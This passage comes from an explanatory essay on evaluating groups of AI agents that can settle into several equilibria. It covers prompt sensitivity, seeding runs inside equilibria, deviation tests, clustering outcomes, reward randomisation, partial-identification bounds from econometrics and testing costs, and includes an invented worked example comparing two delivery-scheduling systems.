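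*A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) applies a similar procedure to simulated shipping companies that choose routes and prices. Its search starts from 110 sets of shipping services, including an empty market and 100 random sets. A separate check then tests whether any single exit, entry or change of route would be profitable. If one would, the search makes that change and continues. The check can cover every such change because the model has a finite list of possible services, whereas tests of AI agents seldom have a finite list of options.

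For language models, prompt wording should be among the first things to vary. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt gave their persona in plain form, and 23.0% when it described the same persona at more length. Reframing the game changed the cooperation rate by at most 19.3 percentage points, and reformatting the history changed it by at most 6.2.

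These effects can depend on the partner. When GPT-5.2 played fixed opponents instead of its own copy, changing the persona shifted cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. With DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was smaller between copies than against fixed opponents. An evaluator therefore can't measure a prompt's effect on one agent and assume the same effect for a group. These results don't show that the pairs moved between equilibria, since mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium if both agents know that the tenth round is the last.

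### Starting inside a candidate equilibrium

An evaluator can start a run inside an equilibrium by giving the agents the history they would have if they had already been playing it. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful encounters that all used the same name, and found that Llama 3.1 groups abandon the weaker of two names. Groups that had agreed on a name by themselves kept it indefinitely.

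A model may react differently to a history it didn't produce, especially if the messages in it don't sound like its own. Alternatively, the evaluator can have scripted agents play the equilibrium for a few rounds and then replace them with the real ones. If an ordinary run has reached the equilibrium, the evaluator can save its final state and restart from there.

The result depends on how long each test runs. Suppose 20 groups each stay at an equilibrium for 100 rounds. If the chance of leaving is the same in every round, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But at 0.15% per round, a group would have a 78% chance of leaving within 1,000 rounds. An evaluator should therefore run at least some of these tests for as long as the deployment will last.

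### Testing single deviations

A group can stay in a state without being in equilibrium, because the agents may not have found a better option. To check, the evaluator can reset a settled run and change one agent's behaviour, as in the test for pricing agents. The evaluator should repeat this often enough to average out chance. The other agents must remain free to respond, since their strategies may include retaliation.

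Qian's exceptional run shows why this matters. If the bonus for sharing a position was at most 1, an agent at position 0 earned at most 7 per round and could have earned 8.4 by moving alone to position 12. In that case the group was not in equilibrium, and it might have moved if the run had continued past 18 rounds.

The alternative strategies could include always defecting, copying the partner, and using a model instructed to exploit the others. If an agent gains more than the sampling error by switching to one of them, the state is not an equilibrium. If none of them produces such a gain, the evaluator may still have missed a better one.

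### Grouping end states

The evaluator first has to decide when a run has settled. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took the average number of letters in use over the last 50 encounters as a run's final level. They counted the run as settled once the number never again exceeded that level by more than 0.5. Their main result held when they repeated the analysis with looser and stricter limits. Runs that are still changing, or that cycle among several states, need a category of their own.

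The groups should reflect what the agents do as well as their scores. In Nash's version of Battle of the Sexes, both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 3, so a histogram of totals would show one spike. Pant and Yu's methods include a dip test, which checks whether a sample has more than one peak, but it could not separate these equilibria using only the totals.

Trained agents' policies may be too complex to compare directly. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) groups them by their cross-play scores. It pairs every policy with every other and puts two in the same group if they do well and badly with the same partners. In the cat-and-dog game, agents that use "on" for cat would form one group and those that use it for dog another, although all score 10 in self-play. The experimenter has to choose the number of groups, so it's worth checking whether the conclusions change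 with one more or one fewer.

Once the groups are clear, their frequencies are easy to report. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them for simulated populations that use strategies written by language models. With one GPT-5.4 Mini prompt, 53% of 500 runs ended with cooperative strategies, 45% with neutral ones and 2% with aggressive ones. Summarizing these results as "mostly cooperative" would be true but would leave out almost half the runs.

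### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies each offer a system of ten agents that schedule deliveries. An evaluator runs each system 100 times from the planned starting conditions, then 20 more times starting in each candidate equilibrium. The metric is the share of deliveries that arrive on time.

| System and end state | Ordinary runs that ended there | On time | Stayed when started there | Profitable deviation found |
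|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one shared schedule | 95 | 96% | 20 of 20 | No |
| A: two rival schedules | 5 | 40% | 20 of 20 | No |
| A: every agent waits for the others | 0 | 10% | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| B: one shared schedule | 80 | 90% | 20 of 20 | No |
| B: two rival schedules | 20 | 80% | 20 of 20 | No |
| B: every agent waits for the others | 0 | 15% | 1 of 20 | Yes |

System A has the higher mean, 93.2% against 88%, but its worst equilibrium yields 40%, while B's yields 80%. Waiting doesn't count as an equilibrium for either system, because an agent gains by acting and nearly all groups soon leave that state. A test of five ordinary runs of A would have missed the rival schedules 77% of the time, making A look better in every respect.

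The evaluator can also work out how common the bad equilibrium would have to be for A to lose its lead. If A reaches it with probability q, A's mean is 96 − 56q, which falls below 88 when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. The 95% interval for q, based on 5 runs in 100, is 1.6% to 11.3%, so A very probably has the higher mean under the tested conditions, though it might not if deployed groups start differently.

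A customer who can spot and restart a failing group should probably choose A, but one who would lose a contract if fewer than 70% of deliveries arrived on time has good reason to choose B.

### Searching for different equilibria

Some equilibria are hard to reach from any ordinary starting point. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, illustrate this with a stag hunt that pays 4 each for hunting stag together and 1 each for both hunting hare. A player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 3, and the stag hunter gets c, which can be very negative. They prove that policy-gradient learners with random starting policies reach all stag with probability at most

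1 − 1/(1 + ε)², where ε = (4 − 3)/(1 − c).

With c = −100, this is about 2%, so an evaluator would need roughly 150 runs or more for a 95% chance of seeing all stag at least once.

Reward randomisation changes the payoffs instead of the starting policies. The experimenter draws random payoffs, trains agents on the altered game, and tests the resulting policies in the original one. In some of the altered games, hunting stag alone carries little or no penalty, so the agents easily learn to hunt stag. Tang and colleagues prove that, however large the penalty is in the original game, N such attempts have a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ of finding the equilibrium in which all agents hunt stag, so six attempts are enough for 95%.

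Policies that are stable in an altered game may not be stable in the original, so Tang and colleagues train the best ones further with the original payoffs. They tried the full method on Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In the harsher of two versions, training many agents in parallel on the original rewards produced no cooperation and an average reward of 3.3. Reward randomisation found cooperative play with a reward of 8.9. The further training worked best when it started from agents that had got no reward for eating each other. They ran each experiment only three times, but the difference in reward is much larger than the variation between runs.

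This method searches for policies with high payoffs. An evaluator who wants to find the whole range of equilibria should keep every distinct policy, including those with low payoffs, and test each in the original game. Evaluators usually can't retrain a commercial language model, but they can raise the reward for one option during the first few rounds, then restore the original payoffs and see whether the agents' behaviour lasts.

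Other methods train partners that are deliberately incompatible. Given an existing policy π₁, a simple version looks for a new policy π that maximises

J(π, π) − λJ(π, π₁),

where J is the joint reward and λ sets how much incompatibility counts. If π₁ uses "on" for cat, the new policy does best by using it for dog. But a policy could also score well by recognising unfamiliar partners and failing on purpose. The evaluator therefore has to look at what the agents actually do. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this by putting eight trained partners in identical situations in a cooking game. In one of them, some partners moved left while others went up to the pot, which is direct evidence of different conventions.

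Populations that train in self-play contain many copies of conventions that are easy to learn and few of the others. Sriraman and colleagues correct for this by giving each group of policies equal weight, which raised an agent's score with new partners by up to 40% in one test. They also trained partners that can follow several conventions but not all of them. In a manufacturing task, agents trained by an earlier method scored about 81 with partners that each stuck to one convention, but about 3 with the adaptable partners, because agent and partner each waited for the other to commit. An evaluator who searches only for different fixed partners could miss such a deadlock.

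### Bounds when the selection rule is unknown

Economists face a similar problem with data on competing companies. Suppose two airlines are considering a route that is profitable for either one alone but not for both. In one equilibrium only the first airline enters, in the other only the second does, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. Tamer showed in 2003 that the data can still narrow down the payoffs without any assumption about selection, and Ciliberto and Tamer applied this to airline markets in 2009. Economists call this partial identification, because the data support a range of values instead of one estimate.

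If companies always play some pure equilibrium, then for any outcome y,

P(y is the only equilibrium) ≤ P(y occurs) ≤ P(y is an equilibrium).

*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) uses a simple entry game of this kind. Suppose each airline's profit from serving a route alone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. A rival's entry lowers the first airline's profit by θ₁ and the second's by θ₂. Both then enter on a share (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) of routes. If the data show both on 25% of routes, only the first on 50% and only the second on 25%, the inequalities allow any θ₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, with θ₂ falling from 0.67 to 0.5 as θ₁ rises. More data would make the three percentages more precise but would not reduce these ranges to single values.

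A known selection rule would let the data determine both parameters. For example, if a fair coin decided between the airlines whenever both equilibria existed, the same data would give θ₁ ≈ 0.36 and θ₂ ≈ 0.61. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) makes this point for a game with three companies, and adds that researchers typically have no reason to believe in a particular rule.

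An evaluator can also use this inequality to predict outcomes. Suppose a system will run at 100 sites, and tests suggest that 60 sites have only a good equilibrium, 10 have only a bad one and 30 have both. Between 60 and 90 sites will then reach the good equilibrium. A test from one starting condition might find it at 85 sites, but that figure depends partly on the starting condition.

Reporting results with and without each extra assumption shows how much that assumption narrows them. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) analyses airline data once with no assumption about selection and once assuming that the selection probabilities are the same in every market. An evaluator could likewise report the range of 60% to 90% first, then the figure of 85% that holds if deployed groups start the same way as the tested groups.

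That assumption can fail after an update. *Multiple Treatments with Strategic Interaction* (2018) notes that researchers seldom know the selection rule, and know even less about how it changes when the companies' costs change. In the example, a new model version could lower the share of good outcomes from 90% to 60% without changing any site's equilibria.

### Which equilibria should count

Ordinary runs can miss equilibria that a deployed group could reach, because the group may inherit a history that no test included. But it is too loose to count every equilibrium that theory allows, particularly in repeated games, where threats can sustain almost any division of payoffs.

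A reasonable standard is to count an equilibrium if the evaluator has found no agent that would gain by deviating alone, the agents stay there despite small disturbances for as long as the deployment will last, and they could realistically reach it. They could get there through an ordinary start, an accident, a change of members, or an attack by a critical mass of agents. The evaluator should write down the accepted routes before seeing the results, since it would otherwise be easy to dismiss an embarrassing equilibrium as contrived.

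If an equilibrium would cause severe harm, the route to it need not be common. In the delivery example, suppose system B had a third state that never appeared in ordinary runs but lasted whenever the evaluator started a group in it. That state should count if a server failure could plausibly put the agents in it, and the report should give the possible server failure as the reason for counting it.

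Some states last even though an agent could gain by changing its own behavior. They matter as much as equilibria to the people affected by the result, so the report should include them, with the same information about how often they occur and how long they last. It should list them separately from the equilibrium range because they aren't equilibria.

### Cost

Running every combination is expensive. Five starting histories, three prompts, three sets of partners and three group sizes make 135 combinations, and running each one 59 times would take 7,965 runs. Qian's study cost $138.76 for about 43,000 model calls, which works out to a little over a dollar for a run with 20 agents and 18 rounds. At that price, all 7,965 runs would cost around $9,000, and far more if the agents wrote long messages or used tools.

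Drawing a random combination for each run needs fewer runs. Fifty-nine such runs have a 95% chance of showing any given outcome that occurs in at least 5% of runs across the whole mixture. They would probably miss an outcome that occurs in only one of the 135 combinations, even if it always occurs there. A 95% chance of seeing such an outcome takes 403 runs, still about a twentieth of the full set.

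Starting groups inside a suspected equilibrium saves even more runs. If a group reaches a bad equilibrium once in 1,000 ordinary runs, it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but 20 runs that start inside it may be enough to show that groups usually stay. This works only for equilibria that someone has thought of, so ordinary runs are still necessary.

Evaluators can also do more runs in the conditions where results vary. In Qian's experiment, all eight runs ended in exactly the same place in the three conditions where position 0 had a higher payoff than position 12. The mixed results came from conditions where neither position dominated. A few runs per condition can locate these boundary cases, and the evaluator can then use the remaining runs near them.

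### Ranges too wide to guide a decision

A customer might reasonably complain that "between 40% and 96%" doesn't help them choose a system. Economists have the same difficulty. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) describes one range of possible values as unbounded and quite large.

The range of outcomes across equilibria can also be narrow. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) measures the gap between the highest and lowest outcomes in about 3.3 million versions of a market model with several equilibria. In the most common pattern, the choice between the two stable equilibria determines which company occupies the market but doesn't affect the companies' total surplus. Equilibrium selection then matters to the companies but not to a regulator concerned only with that total.

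When the range is wide, a single average relies on an assumption about how often each equilibrium will occur, and the customer may know more about that than the evaluator. In the delivery example, the customer needs to judge whether A's agents will end up with rival schedules more than 14% of the time, which is easier than judging every detail of how they interact. If nobody can judge this, the developer can try to remove the bad equilibrium, for instance by having one agent publish the schedule that the others must use. The evaluator can then repeat the runs that started in that equilibrium.
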